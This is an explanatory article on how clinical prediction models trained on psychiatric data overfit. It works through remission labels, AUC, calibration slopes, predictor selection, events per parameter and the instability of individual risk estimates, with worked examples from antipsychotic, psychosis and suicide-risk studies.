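# Overfitting in clinical prediction models trained on psychiatric data

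## What does it mean for a psychiatric prediction model to overfit?

A clinical prediction model uses several facts about a patient, called predictors, to estimate a probability or produce a score for a diagnosis, an outcome or a response to treatment. Predictors might include age, a symptom score and a brain measurement. The model may be a regression equation that a doctor could work out on paper, or a machine-learning program such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Developers fit the model to patients whose outcomes they already know so that it can predict outcomes for other patients. A model overfits when it captures chance patterns in the original patients' data that do not recur in new patients. Its predictions are then less accurate for new patients than its performance on the original patients suggested.

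### Predicting remission

A team led by Adam Chekroud at Yale University built models to predict the chance that a patient with schizophrenia would be in remission four weeks after starting an antipsychotic. *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, a May 2024 news article from the American Psychiatric Association, describes the design. The team gave a learning algorithm more than 200 demographic and clinical variables from five trials that had compared antipsychotics with placebo in a total of 1,513 patients. The trials used nearly the same measurements but enrolled different groups of people, such as older adults in one and young adults in a first episode of psychosis in another.

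Developers train a model to predict a label, the recorded outcome for each patient, so someone must first define remission. Opler, Yang and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical validation of the criteria for symptom remission in schizophrenia*, examined criteria that use eight items from the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a clinician's rating of symptoms. All eight items must score 3 ("mild") or lower for at least six months. A four-week trial is too short to check the six-month requirement, so its label can use only the severity requirement. A patient with seven items at 3 and one at 4 is then labelled as not remitted, but a slightly more generous interviewer would have scored the last item 3 and changed the label. Researchers can also use response instead of remission, for instance a 50% fall in the scale score. The Yale team tried four such definitions.

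Psychiatric prediction models are trained on several kinds of data. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) notes that trial data are generally of high quality, but that trial participants may not resemble patients in ordinary clinics. Registries and routine health records cover more patients, and more typical ones, but they often lack useful predictors, and the timing of measurements varies. Some teams use questionnaires or brain scans. *Digital Phenotyping* (2023) deals with predictors from smartphones and wearable devices.

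Models also differ in purpose. Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate what will happen later. A third type estimates response to a particular treatment and is commonly, if a little confusingly, called "predictive". A model's purpose determines which predictors it can legitimately use. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, give the example of depression in pregnancy. A diagnostic model can use an anxiety questionnaire that a woman fills in on the same day as the depression questionnaire, but a prognostic model meant for the start of pregnancy cannot, because the answers don't exist yet. Only 15 of the more than 83 variables in their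 data remained after this kind of filtering.

The remission model is a treatment-response model that estimates a patient's chance of remission on the drug. A high estimate doesn't show that the drug will cause the remission, because some of the same patients would have improved on placebo.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the finished model meets ten new patients, four of whom go on to remit. These figures are invented.

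| Patient | Predicted chance of remission | In remission at week 4? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | Yes |
| B | 70% | Yes |
| C | 65% | No |
| D | 55% | Yes |
| E | 45% | No |
| F | 40% | No |
| G | 30% | Yes |
| H | 25% | No |
| I | 15% | No |
| J | 10% | No |

The most common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), also called the c-index. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who remitted a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, four remitters and six non-remitters make 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six non-remitters, D outranks five and G outranks three, so the model ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.83.

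Unlike the AUC, a yes-or-no prediction requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the model predicts remission for A, B, C and D. Sensitivity is the share of actual remitters whom the model correctly identifies, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-remitters whom it correctly identifies, here five of six, or 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 79%. Plain accuracy is almost the same in this table, at eight correct predictions out of ten, but the two measures can differ widely when the outcome is rare. If 5 patients in 100 attempt suicide, a rule that predicts "no attempt" for everyone is right 95% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

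Lowering the cut-off to 28% would also identify G, raising sensitivity to 100%, but it would wrongly flag E and F, reducing specificity to 50%. The best cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Karvelis, Felsky and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating biomarkers and prediction models with E2P Simulator*, contrast two cases. In suicide screening in primary care, a cut-off below 5% makes sense because a safety plan imposes little burden and a missed case can be fatal. Starting clozapine in early psychosis calls for a cut-off above 50% because the drug has side effects and requires monitoring.

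Karvelis and colleagues also warn that sensitivity and specificity do not account for how common the outcome is. In the table, three of the four positive predictions are correct. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity but only 50 in 1,000 patients had the outcome, it would identify about 38 of them and produce about 158 false positives. Only 19% of its positive predictions would be correct.

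All these measures describe how well the model tells patients apart. Calibration describes how closely its predicted probabilities match what happens. The ten predictions add up to 4.4 remissions, and 4 occurred. The five patients with the highest predictions average 64%, and three of them remitted; the other five average 24%, and one remitted. That is good agreement, though ten patients are too few to establish that the model is well calibrated. Halving every probability in the table would not change the order of the patients, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but the model would predict only 2.2 remissions and patient A's predicted chance would fall to about 43%. A psychiatrist who relied on those numbers would be too pessimistic about nearly everyone. Predictions can also be too extreme, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low. A calibration slope below 1 indicates this and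 is the usual sign of overfitting.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends focusing on discrimination (the ranking that the AUC measures), calibration, and clinical utility (whether decisions made with the model turn out better on average).

### Signal, noise and optimism

Developers fit a model to data from one group of patients, called the training data, and test it on data from other patients, called the test data.

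Training data contain signal and noise. Signal is a relation between predictors and outcome that holds in the wider population and so recurs in new samples. Noise is specific to the sample and comes from sources such as chance differences in who enrolled, a patient's poor sleep before the rating interview, or an error in recording a diagnosis. Suppose that patients with a shorter illness remit more often in this trial and others like it, and that the eleven left-handed patients in this trial also happened to do well. The relation with illness duration is signal and the relation with left-handedness is noise, but nothing in the training data shows which is which, so a procedure that fits these patients as closely as possible will use both.

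Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, define overfitting as a model fitting "unimportant idiosyncrasies in the development data" to the point that it performs poorly in new data. Efthimiou and colleagues define it by the result, as very good performance in the training data followed by failure in new data. The first definition is safer because it specifies the cause, and a model can do badly on new patients for reasons unrelated to idiosyncrasies in the training data.

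Underfitting, the opposite of overfitting, occurs when a model is too simple to capture the signal, as when a developer predicts remission from sex alone. An underfitted model performs poorly both in the training data and in new patients, but it can still seem reliable because its performance is similar in both. As developers add complexity, error in the training data keeps falling and can reach zero, while error in new patients falls and then rises.

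A model's performance in its training data is called its apparent performance. Optimism is the apparent performance minus the performance expected in new patients from the same population. For example, a remission model with an apparent AUC of 0.80 that would achieve 0.70 in the next thousand patients from the same kind of trial has an optimism of 0.10. Collins and colleagues expect a non-negligible amount of optimism in most healthcare datasets, with less as the number of patients grows. Overfitting is therefore a matter of degree, and a mildly overfitted model may still be useful.

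Developers seldom have a second large sample of patients on which to test a model. Internal validation uses only the development data to estimate how the model would perform in new patients from the same population. One method is cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another study, place or period. If those patients resemble the original ones, the test shows whether the performance is reproducible. If they differ, it also tests transportability, which is how well the model keeps its performance in a different population or setting.

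### Three explanations for a disappointing result

Suppose the remission model has an AUC of 0.80 in its developers' report and 0.60 at a hospital in another country. The drop has at least three possible explanations, which can occur together, although people tend to call any such drop overfitting.

The model may have learned noise. If so, the problem is in the model itself, and the weight it gives to left-handedness will make predictions worse even for the next patient at the original clinic. More training patients or a simpler model would have helped, but a better test would only have measured the problem more accurately.

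The announced figure may have been too high, even though the model itself may be reasonable. Developers sometimes report apparent performance as if it applied to new patients. They may split their data at random, dislike the result and split again until the test looks good, a temptation that both Efthimiou and colleagues and Collins and colleagues describe. Leakage can also inflate the figure, because the model is trained with information that would not be available for a new patient. If the test set is small, the figure can be high by luck. In the table above, the same model with the same ten predictions would have had an AUC of 0.95 instead of 0.83 if patient G had failed to remit.

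Overfitting and inflated performance estimates often occur together, because a model that has fitted more noise looks better on the data used to develop it. But if a team tests a badly overfitted model properly, the low AUC it reports is an accurate estimate of the model's poor performance.

Finally, a sound model may predict poorly because it is used on different patients. A rule fitted to young adults in a first episode of psychosis may work well for them but badly for older adults who have been ill for decades, if different things predict remission in the two groups. Enrolling ten times as many young adults would not fix that. Even if the predictors work the same way in both groups, the remission rate may differ. If 40% of patients remit in the trials and 20% at the hospital, the predicted probabilities will be too high at the hospital, although the model may still rank patients equally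 well. Costa and colleagues point out that internal validation cannot detect such problems, because it doesn't account for differences in the mix of patients or in clinical practice. Collins and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model valid once and for all, because variation between places and periods is to be expected.

The AUCs of 0.80 and 0.60 alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the model's AUC in a large new sample from the original population helps. If 0.80 was the apparent AUC and the model scores 0.70 in the new sample, then half of the fall to 0.60 is optimism and the other half came with the change of patients.

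### Why psychiatry is exposed

Prediction models overfit in every branch of medicine, but psychiatric data make it easier because the number of patients with the outcome is often small. The risk depends less on the total sample size than on the number of patients in the rarer outcome group relative to the number of candidate predictors. The five antipsychotic trials averaged about 300 patients each. If 40% of them had remitted, a model fitted to a single trial would have had about 120 remissions and more than 200 variables, which is less than one remission per variable. An adequate ratio is even harder to achieve for rarer outcomes, such as suicide or the onset of psychosis.

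The predictors are also weak. Karvelis and colleagues give a formula that converts the difference between two groups into an AUC:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A predictor with d = 0.2, conventionally called a small effect, has an AUC of 0.56 on its own. With d = 0.5, a medium effect, the AUC is 0.64. Developers respond by combining many weak predictors, but each added predictor is another chance to fit noise. Because the real effects are so small, a chance pattern can easily look as strong as a real one.

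Some of the labels in psychiatric training data are also wrong. Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, observe that psychiatry relies more than other specialties on subjective and indirect measurement of symptoms. No blood test can establish whether a patient has schizophrenia or has recovered from it, so the label depends on a clinician's judgment, and another clinician may judge differently.

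Patients who share a diagnosis may also differ more than its name suggests. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* (2023) describes the disorders in the standard diagnostic manuals as heterogeneous in their causes, symptoms and response to treatment. A sample of 300 patients with schizophrenia may therefore contain several smaller groups for whom different predictors matter, which leaves fewer patients from whom to learn each pattern. Another hospital's patients may include the same groups in different proportions, so even a model that had learned every pattern correctly could perform differently there.

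## How does a model learn chance patterns, and what do they do to a new patient's risk estimate?

Developers fit a model by choosing its coefficients, usually one for each predictor, so that its predictions come as close as possible to outcomes they already know. Those outcomes reflect both real relationships with the predictors and chance, and the model's predictions can get closer to them by matching either.

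Suppose that 40% of patients in the trial's population remit, regardless of handedness, but that eight of the eleven left-handed patients described earlier happened to remit. A result at least that good occurs by chance about 3 times in 100. A model with handedness as its only predictor will then estimate a 73% chance of remission for every left-handed patient, because that figure fits the eleven best, even though a new left-handed patient's real chance is still 40%.

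The correct coefficient for handedness was zero. But the fitting procedure picks the coefficient with the lowest error in the training data, and a nonzero value almost always fits those data slightly better. Adding an irrelevant predictor to a least-squares regression therefore never raises the training error and nearly always lowers it. In new patients, any nonzero coefficient for such a predictor makes the predictions worse on average.

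Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares fitting a model to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. A poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, but with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit it and be chosen. Each possible setting of the model's coefficients is like an archer, and its fit to the training data is like the single shot. Seldin adds that the variety of candidates matters more than their number, because when one setting fits well by chance, others that make similar predictions tend to as well.

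### Fifty predictors that mean nothing

Least-squares regression on pure noise shows how large the effect can be, because statisticians can calculate the expected errors exactly. Suppose a team has n = 100 patients and uses p = 50 predictors to predict a continuous outcome, such as the change in a symptom score. None of the predictors has any relation to the outcome, which varies around its average with variance σ².

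The 100 outcomes are a point in a space of 100 dimensions. With 50 coefficients to adjust, the model can reach any point on a flat surface of 50 dimensions inside that space, and least squares picks the point on the surface nearest to the outcomes. Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average half of its squared length lies along the surface, where the model can match it. The other half remains as error:

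Training error = σ² × (1 − p/n) = 0.50σ²

The usual summary of fit is R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for. For a regression with an intercept, p predictors and n patients, the expected R-squared on pure noise is p/(n − 1). With 50 predictors and 100 patients, that is 50/99, or about 0.51, so the model would appear to explain half of the variation in patients' outcomes.

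In a new patient, the 50 coefficients ought to be zero and are not. Each one adds a small random push to the prediction, and the pushes accumulate:

Error in new patients = σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) = σ² × (1 + 50/49) ≈ 2.02σ²

Predicting the average outcome for everyone would give an error of σ². The fitted model's error on new patients is twice that, and four times its training error.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split into parts the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new patients. If the same 100 patients, with the same predictor values, went through the trial again and had new outcomes, the model's error would rise from 0.50σ² to 1.50σ², because the model had fitted chance variation in the first outcomes. The remaining 0.52σ² arises because new patients have new combinations of predictor values, some of them in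 regions where the training data constrained the model only loosely.

The damage grows slowly at first and then very fast. These are the expected values for 100 patients, with both errors in units of σ²:

| Irrelevant predictors | Apparent R-squared | Training error | Error in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
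| 80 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 5.21 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 11.00 |

With 1,000 patients instead of 100, the 50 irrelevant predictors would do little harm. The training error would be 0.95σ² and the error in new patients would be 1.05σ².

The error formulas assume least squares without an intercept, noise with the same variance for every patient, and normally distributed predictors. They also require p to be smaller than n − 1, and models with more parameters than patients can behave quite differently. The assumption about the predictors matters most in practice. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated this case, with 100 observations and 50 variables, and found the formulas extremely accurate for normal predictors and nearly as good for evenly spread ones. When the predictors had long tails, the extra error in new cases was considerably higher than the formulas predicted. Many psychiatric predictors have long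 tails. For example, the number of previous admissions is zero or one for most patients and thirty for a few.

### Bias and variance

In practice, at least some predictors are usually informative. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the gap between training error and error on new data in this kind of regression does not depend on the true coefficients if the true relation is linear. Fifty informative predictors therefore add exactly as much noise as fifty useless ones. They also add signal, and whether that outweighs the noise depends on the number of patients.

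Statisticians describe the exchange by splitting the expected error in new patients into three terms:

Expected error = σ² + bias² + variance

The first term is the variation that no model using these predictors could remove. Bias is the difference between the right prediction and the average prediction the method would give if the team repeated the study many times with new patients. Variance is how much the predictions would scatter around that average across repetitions. The pure-noise regression has no bias, because its coefficients average out to their true value of zero over many trials. Its entire excess error of 1.02σ² is variance. The team runs its study only once, so an accurate average doesn't make its own predictions accurate.

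Simple models tend to have more bias and less variance. Suppose a team has ten strong predictors and forty weak ones, all unrelated to each other, and the forty together account for 0.2σ² of the variation in the outcome. With 100 patients, a regression on all fifty has an expected error of 2.02σ², as before. Dropping the forty weak predictors raises the unexplained variation from σ² to 1.2σ², but it lowers the expected error in new patients to 1.2σ² × (1 + 10/89), or 1.33σ². The smaller model predicts much better even though it omits predictors that carry real information. With 1,000 patients, the larger model is better, with an expected error of 1.05σ² compared with 1.21σ² for the smaller one. The two models have equal expected error at about 250 patients.

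This is usually the case in psychiatry, where many predictors have small but real effects. Even a well-established risk factor can make a model worse if the study is too small to estimate its coefficient accurately.

### Choosing predictors by their results

Few teams would put 50 predictors into a regression on 100 patients. Many would first look for the predictors that seem to matter, but this usually hides the overfitting without removing it.

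The simplest way to choose predictors is to test each one's association with the outcome separately and keep those with a p-value below 0.05. An irrelevant predictor passes this test 5% of the time, so a team that screens 200 irrelevant predictors will keep ten on average. If the predictors are correlated, the average is still ten, but they tend to pass in groups. With 100 patients, a predictor needs a correlation of about 0.2 with the outcome to pass, so every predictor in the final model has at least that correlation in the sample. If the predictors are independent of each other, a regression on the ten selected will have an apparent R-squared of roughly 0.4, compared with an average of 0.10 for ten irrelevant predictors chosen in advance.

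Stepwise selection automates the search. It usually starts with no predictors, adds the one that most improves the fit, removes any that are no longer significant, and repeats until no predictor qualifies to be added or removed. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed that this kind of selection commonly identified unrelated variables as significant. He used a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, one of which served as the outcome.

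Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated the exercise 10,000 times with 40 rows and 20 unrelated variables. They let variables in at a p-value of 0.15 or less, their software's default. When stepwise selection chose a variable, its 95% confidence interval contained the true value of zero only about 42% of the time. With a stricter entry level of 0.05, that figure would have been 0%, because a variable then enters only if its interval excludes zero.

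Their second experiment is closer to psychiatric data. They gave one of eight predictors a weak but real effect, with a true coefficient of 0.05, and again drew 40 observations at a time. When stepwise selection picked this predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. In so small a sample, an effect of 0.05 cannot reach significance unless chance has exaggerated it, so the predictor was selected only in datasets that overstated its effect. Selection can therefore damage a model even when every selected predictor has a real effect. Lukacs and colleagues stress that stepwise regression was only an example, and that most methods that pick a single best model from a small sample have the same problem.

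The significance tests inside the procedure are also unreliable. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992; a different Freedman), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, found that the real chance of selecting an irrelevant variable can be very different from the nominal one. After several rounds of selection, the model has fitted some of the noise, so the procedure underestimates the remaining noise and tests the next candidate variable too leniently. They considered this a practical concern when there is more than one variable for every four observations. A single antipsychotic trial of the kind the Yale team used, with about 300 patients and more than 200 variables, has more than two for every four.

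Data-driven selection is common in psychiatric research. Of the 220 development studies that Meehan and colleagues reviewed, 27% used forward, backward or stepwise selection, and 25% chose predictors because each was significantly associated with the outcome on its own. Only 9% chose their predictors beforehand from earlier research or clinical knowledge. Costa and colleagues looked at 22 studies from 2022 and 2023 and found some form of data-driven selection in about half.

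A published model with five predictors may therefore have started with 200 candidates. Its capacity to fit noise depends on all 200, because any of them could have matched the outcome by chance, but the final equation shows only the five that were kept.

### Trees and interactions

A decision tree fits noise differently. It splits the patients into two groups by a predictor, such as whether they are older or younger than 30, then splits each group again, each time choosing the split that best separates the outcomes. If nothing stops it, the tree keeps splitting until each branch ends in one patient or a group with identical outcomes, and the training error is zero. The tree then predicts that a new patient will have the same outcome as the training patient at the end of their branch, including any part of that outcome that was due to chance. When the outcomes are pure noise, the error is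 about 2σ², with one σ² from the new patient's own variation and another from the variation copied from the training patient. This is as large as the error of the regression with 50 useless predictors, but the tree can reach it with only a few.

A random forest averages many trees, which cancels some of the noise each tree has copied. How much remains depends on the settings. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) built forests to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using seven predictors in 752 patients, 53 of whom died. They rebuilt the forests on resampled versions of the same data. With the software's default of unlimited depth, a patient's predicted risk moved by 4.7 percentage points on average. With each tree limited to three successive splits, it moved by 1.9 points, about the same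 as for a penalised regression.

Interaction terms let the effect of one predictor depend on another, for example if cannabis use raises the risk of psychosis more in younger patients. Such effects are plausible in psychiatry, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of predictors. Ten predictors form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. If none of those 19,900 interactions were real, testing each at a p-value threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 995 false positives.

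### Why a large dataset can be small

For a yes-or-no outcome, developers judge the size of a dataset by its events per variable, the number of patients with the rarer outcome divided by the number of candidate predictor parameters.

The ratio's denominator is the number of parameters. Age entered as a straight line uses one parameter, while a diagnosis with eleven categories uses ten, because one category serves as the reference group and each of the others is compared with it. The count also includes interactions and any candidate predictors that the developers tried and dropped. Riley and Collins write "events per predictor parameter" to make this explicit.

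The numerator counts only the rarer outcome because the size of that group limits how precisely a study can estimate the difference between the two groups. Suppose a study follows 100 patients, of whom 20 attempt suicide, and compares the two groups' average scores on a hopelessness scale. The standard error of the difference is √(1/20 + 1/80), or 0.25 standard deviations. If the study had 10,000 patients but still only 20 attempts, the standard error would be √(1/20 + 1/9,980), or 0.22. A hundred times as many patients make the comparison only about a tenth more precise, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional small effect, is still smaller than the standard error. For a model with 40 candidate parameters, both studies have half an event per parameter.

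*Clinical-learning versus machine-learning* (Fusar-Poli, Stringer and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that predicts whether patients who came to a London mental health trust with another diagnosis will develop a psychotic disorder. The researchers built it using data from 33,820 patients, of whom 1,001 developed a psychotic disorder (the events). The original version grouped first diagnoses into broad classes, such as mood disorders or anxiety disorders, and used 18 parameters, or about 56 events per parameter. It is clinically reasonable to expect a specific diagnosis to be more informative than a broad one, so the researchers then tried finer diagnoses. Using the diagnostic manual's 62 categories at the next level of detail reduced the ratio to roughly 15 events per parameter, and using its 383 finest subdivisions reduced it to fewer than 3.

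The apparent c-index rose at each step, from 0.800 to 0.811 to 0.833. In 54,716 patients from other parts of the same trust, the finer versions did no better than the broad one, which had a c-index of 0.791 there. Nearly 34,000 patients were more than enough to estimate 18 parameters but too few to estimate almost 400, because some subdivisions had so few patients that one or two cases of psychosis determined their coefficients.

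Rules of thumb ask for at least 10 or 20 events per variable, but no single ratio is safe for every model.

### Predictions that are too extreme

Noise in a model's coefficients usually makes high risk estimates too high and low ones too low in new patients. Each estimated coefficient is the true one plus an error. The errors average out to zero across repeated studies, but in any one study they spread patients' predictions further apart, whether each error is positive or negative. Patients with the highest predictions get them partly because their real risk is high and partly because the errors happened to raise their estimates. The errors have no effect on what happens to these patients, so their predictions tend to be too high.

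Suppose this time that the predictors in the regression with 100 patients and 50 predictors are truly informative and account for half of the variation in the outcome. In new patients, signal then adds σ² to the variance of the predictions and noise adds 1.02σ², so on average about half of any difference between two predictions is real. If the model predicts that a patient will improve by ten points more than average, the patient will on average improve by about five points more than average. The model's expected error is 2.02σ², slightly higher than the 2σ² from predicting the average for everyone, so the noise cancels the benefit of using the predictors.

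For yes-or-no outcomes, the calibration slope measures this excess spread. An analyst takes the model's predicted risks for a set of new patients and fits the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here b is the calibration slope and a is an intercept. If the predictions are right, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, and a slope above 1 that they are too timid. A different kind of error, in which the predictions are too high or too low for everyone, appears in the intercept.

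With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, the true odds are the square root of the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the true odds are 2 to 1, a risk of 67%. A predicted risk of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053, so the true odds are 0.23, a risk of 19%. If a clinic sends home 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, about 19 will have the outcome instead of the five the clinicians expected.

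With an intercept of zero, predicted and actual risk agree at 50%, which suits an outcome that roughly half of patients have, such as remission. For a rare outcome, an overfitted model is usually accurate somewhere near the average risk and wrong above and below it. The table compares two cases, both with a slope of 0.5. In the last column, the intercept is −1.95, so predicted and actual risk agree at 2%.

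| Predicted risk | Actual risk if the model is right at 50% | Actual risk if the model is right at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 19% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 67% | 22% |

Slopes this low occur in practice. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.37 and 0.55 for the worst two. Psychiatric models can have slopes closer to 1. *Development and Validation of a Nonremission Risk Prediction Model in First-Episode Psychosis* describes a 14-variable model built on 673 patients, about half of whom had not remitted after a year. Internal validation gave a slope of 0.84, at which a predicted risk of 80% would correspond to an actual risk of about 76%. The researchers reduced the coefficients to compensate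 and tested the model on a second group of 191 patients. The slope in that group was 0.85, but its confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.27, which is consistent with both serious overfitting and none.

A slope below 1 suggests overfitting but does not prove it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, list other causes of poor calibration, including measurement error that differs between settings and patients who differ from those in the development data. The intercept helps to distinguish these causes. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* reports a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.98 for a score meant to detect people at high risk of psychosis. Its predictions had about the right spread but were too high throughout, so that a predicted 50% corresponded to about 27%. Overfitting does not produce this pattern, but moving a model to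 a population where the outcome is less common does.

The noise that makes predictions too extreme also lowers the AUC, because it changes the order in which the model ranks patients. Extreme predictions would not lower the AUC if the order stayed the same. If signal and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, and the scores are normally distributed in both outcome groups, a model that would have an AUC of 0.75 with perfect coefficients has an AUC of about 0.68. An analyst can correct the spread afterwards by pulling all the predictions towards the average, but that does not restore the order.

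Many psychiatric teams would not notice the problem, because they never test calibration. Meehan and colleagues found an AUC or c-index for 88% of 308 models, but any calibration test for only 22%. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* reports that 97% of external validations of such models included a c-index and 31% included a measure of calibration.

### One patient, a thousand models

The calibration slope describes the average outcome among patients with a given prediction. It does not show how much one patient's prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the study.

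Riley and Collins simulated a population in which half the people have the outcome and a single predictor determines each person's risk. They drew 100 people at random and fitted a model to their data, with the real predictor and ten noise variables as candidate predictors. They used the lasso, a type of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to zero, which should reduce the influence of noise. They repeated this 1,000 times and applied every model to the same new individual, whose true risk was about 50%. The predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. All the models came from the same method and from random samples of the same population, and a research team would have published whichever one its own 100 patients produced.

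Models trained on samples of 5,000 people still gave predictions that varied by roughly ten percentage points in either direction for a person at 50% risk. With samples of 385, the minimum for estimating the population's overall risk to within five percentage points, the average of all predictions was fairly stable, but individual predictions varied a great deal.

In real research nobody knows a patient's true risk, and there is only one sample. Riley and Collins therefore recommend bootstrapping. The developers draw a new sample of the same size from their own patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others are left out. They repeat the entire model-building process on it, including any selection of predictors, and use the resulting model to make a prediction for each of the original patients. They do this at least 200 times, then compare each patient's new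 predictions with the original one. The spread shows how much the predictions depend on which patients happened to be sampled. It cannot reveal an error that all the samples share, such as a diagnosis that the clinic consistently gets wrong.

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a trial dataset of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a lasso model with eight predictors, first to all the patients and then to a random sample of 500, 35 of whom died. In the full dataset, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had alternative predictions between 15% and 25%. In the smaller sample, the alternative predictions ranged from about 0 to 80%.

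The c-index did not reflect this. It was 0.80 in the full data and 0.82 in the small sample, and when Riley and colleagues tested the small-sample bootstrap models on the 500 patients, 95% of the values lay between 0.77 and 0.82. The c-index summarises the ordering of all the pairs of patients, so one person's risk can change a lot while altering the order of only a few pairs, and patients who move up offset others who move down. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* found that deep vein thrombosis models with similar overall performance also gave individuals highly varying predictions.

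Irrelevant predictors widen the spread of a patient's possible risk estimates. Riley and Collins added 20 random variables to seven real predictors in data from 752 patients, 53 of whom died. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the alternative estimates then ranged from about 5% to 70% with ordinary logistic regression and from about 10% to 60% with the lasso. The lasso kept some of the random variables and dropped some of the real predictors, and its selection changed from sample to sample.

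The calibration slope varies in the same way. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) includes an example in which 300 patients are enough for an expected slope of 0.9, which most developers would accept. But the slopes of individual models built on samples of that size varied widely around the average, so a team could follow the calculation exactly and still get a badly overfitted model.

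This instability is the variance term from the error formula, applied to a single patient. It is separate from the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect coefficients. If a patient's true risk is 50%, no amount of data will show whether that patient will relapse. The spread in the model's estimates for that patient, from 14% to 85%, depends on sample size and method, and more patients would narrow it.

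### Decisions about treatment and suicide risk

The harm these errors do depends on the threshold for action. Karvelis and colleagues give the examples of a threshold above 50% for starting clozapine and one below 5% for offering a safety plan. Predictions for the person in the simulation ranged from 14% to 85%, so all 1,000 models would lead to the offer of a safety plan. The decision to start clozapine, however, would depend on which 100 people the researchers had happened to recruit.

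Riley and colleagues make the same point in defence of imperfect models, noting that a patient whose alternative predictions run from 30% to 100% would not be misclassified at a 10% threshold. They add that a model can improve outcomes across a population even if many of its individual predictions are unstable, as may happen when doctors prescribe statins to everyone above a certain cardiovascular risk. That defence works for a service deciding how to distribute a fixed number of clinic places. It is weaker in a consultation, where a psychiatrist and a patient are weighing a drug's side effects against that patient's own chance of relapse. In the heart-attack model built on 500 patients, some people with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15 to 20% chance of falling below a 10% threshold if the model had been built on a different sample.

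Risk estimates that are too high lead to overtreatment. Van Calster and colleagues cite two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold, the first, which was well calibrated, would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206. In psychiatry, overestimating risk might lead to years of antipsychotic medication for a young person who was never likely to develop psychosis.

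Thresholds in suicide prevention are very low, so the lower end of the risk scale matters most. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* presents OxSATS, a model for people who seek care after self-harm, and considers thresholds of 1%, 2% and 5%, with a preference for 1%. At that threshold, the model identified 82% of the people who died within a year, and 54% of those who did not die were below it. If a different model had a slope of 0.5 and was correct at an average risk of 2%, as in the last column of the table, a predicted risk of 0.5% would correspond to an actual risk of 1%. Everyone with a prediction between 0.5% and 1% would then have an actual risk above the 1% threshold, but a service that relied on the prediction might discharge them without follow-up.

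Errors at the upper end are easier to see and limit. OxMIS, a related tool, estimates the one-year risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* found that the tool ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.70, but overestimated risk for the 1.3% of the sample it placed above 5%. The online calculator shows these results only as "above 5%". These patients are far over any likely threshold for extra care, so the lost detail matters little for their care, but the cap doesn't help patients whose predicted risk is too low.

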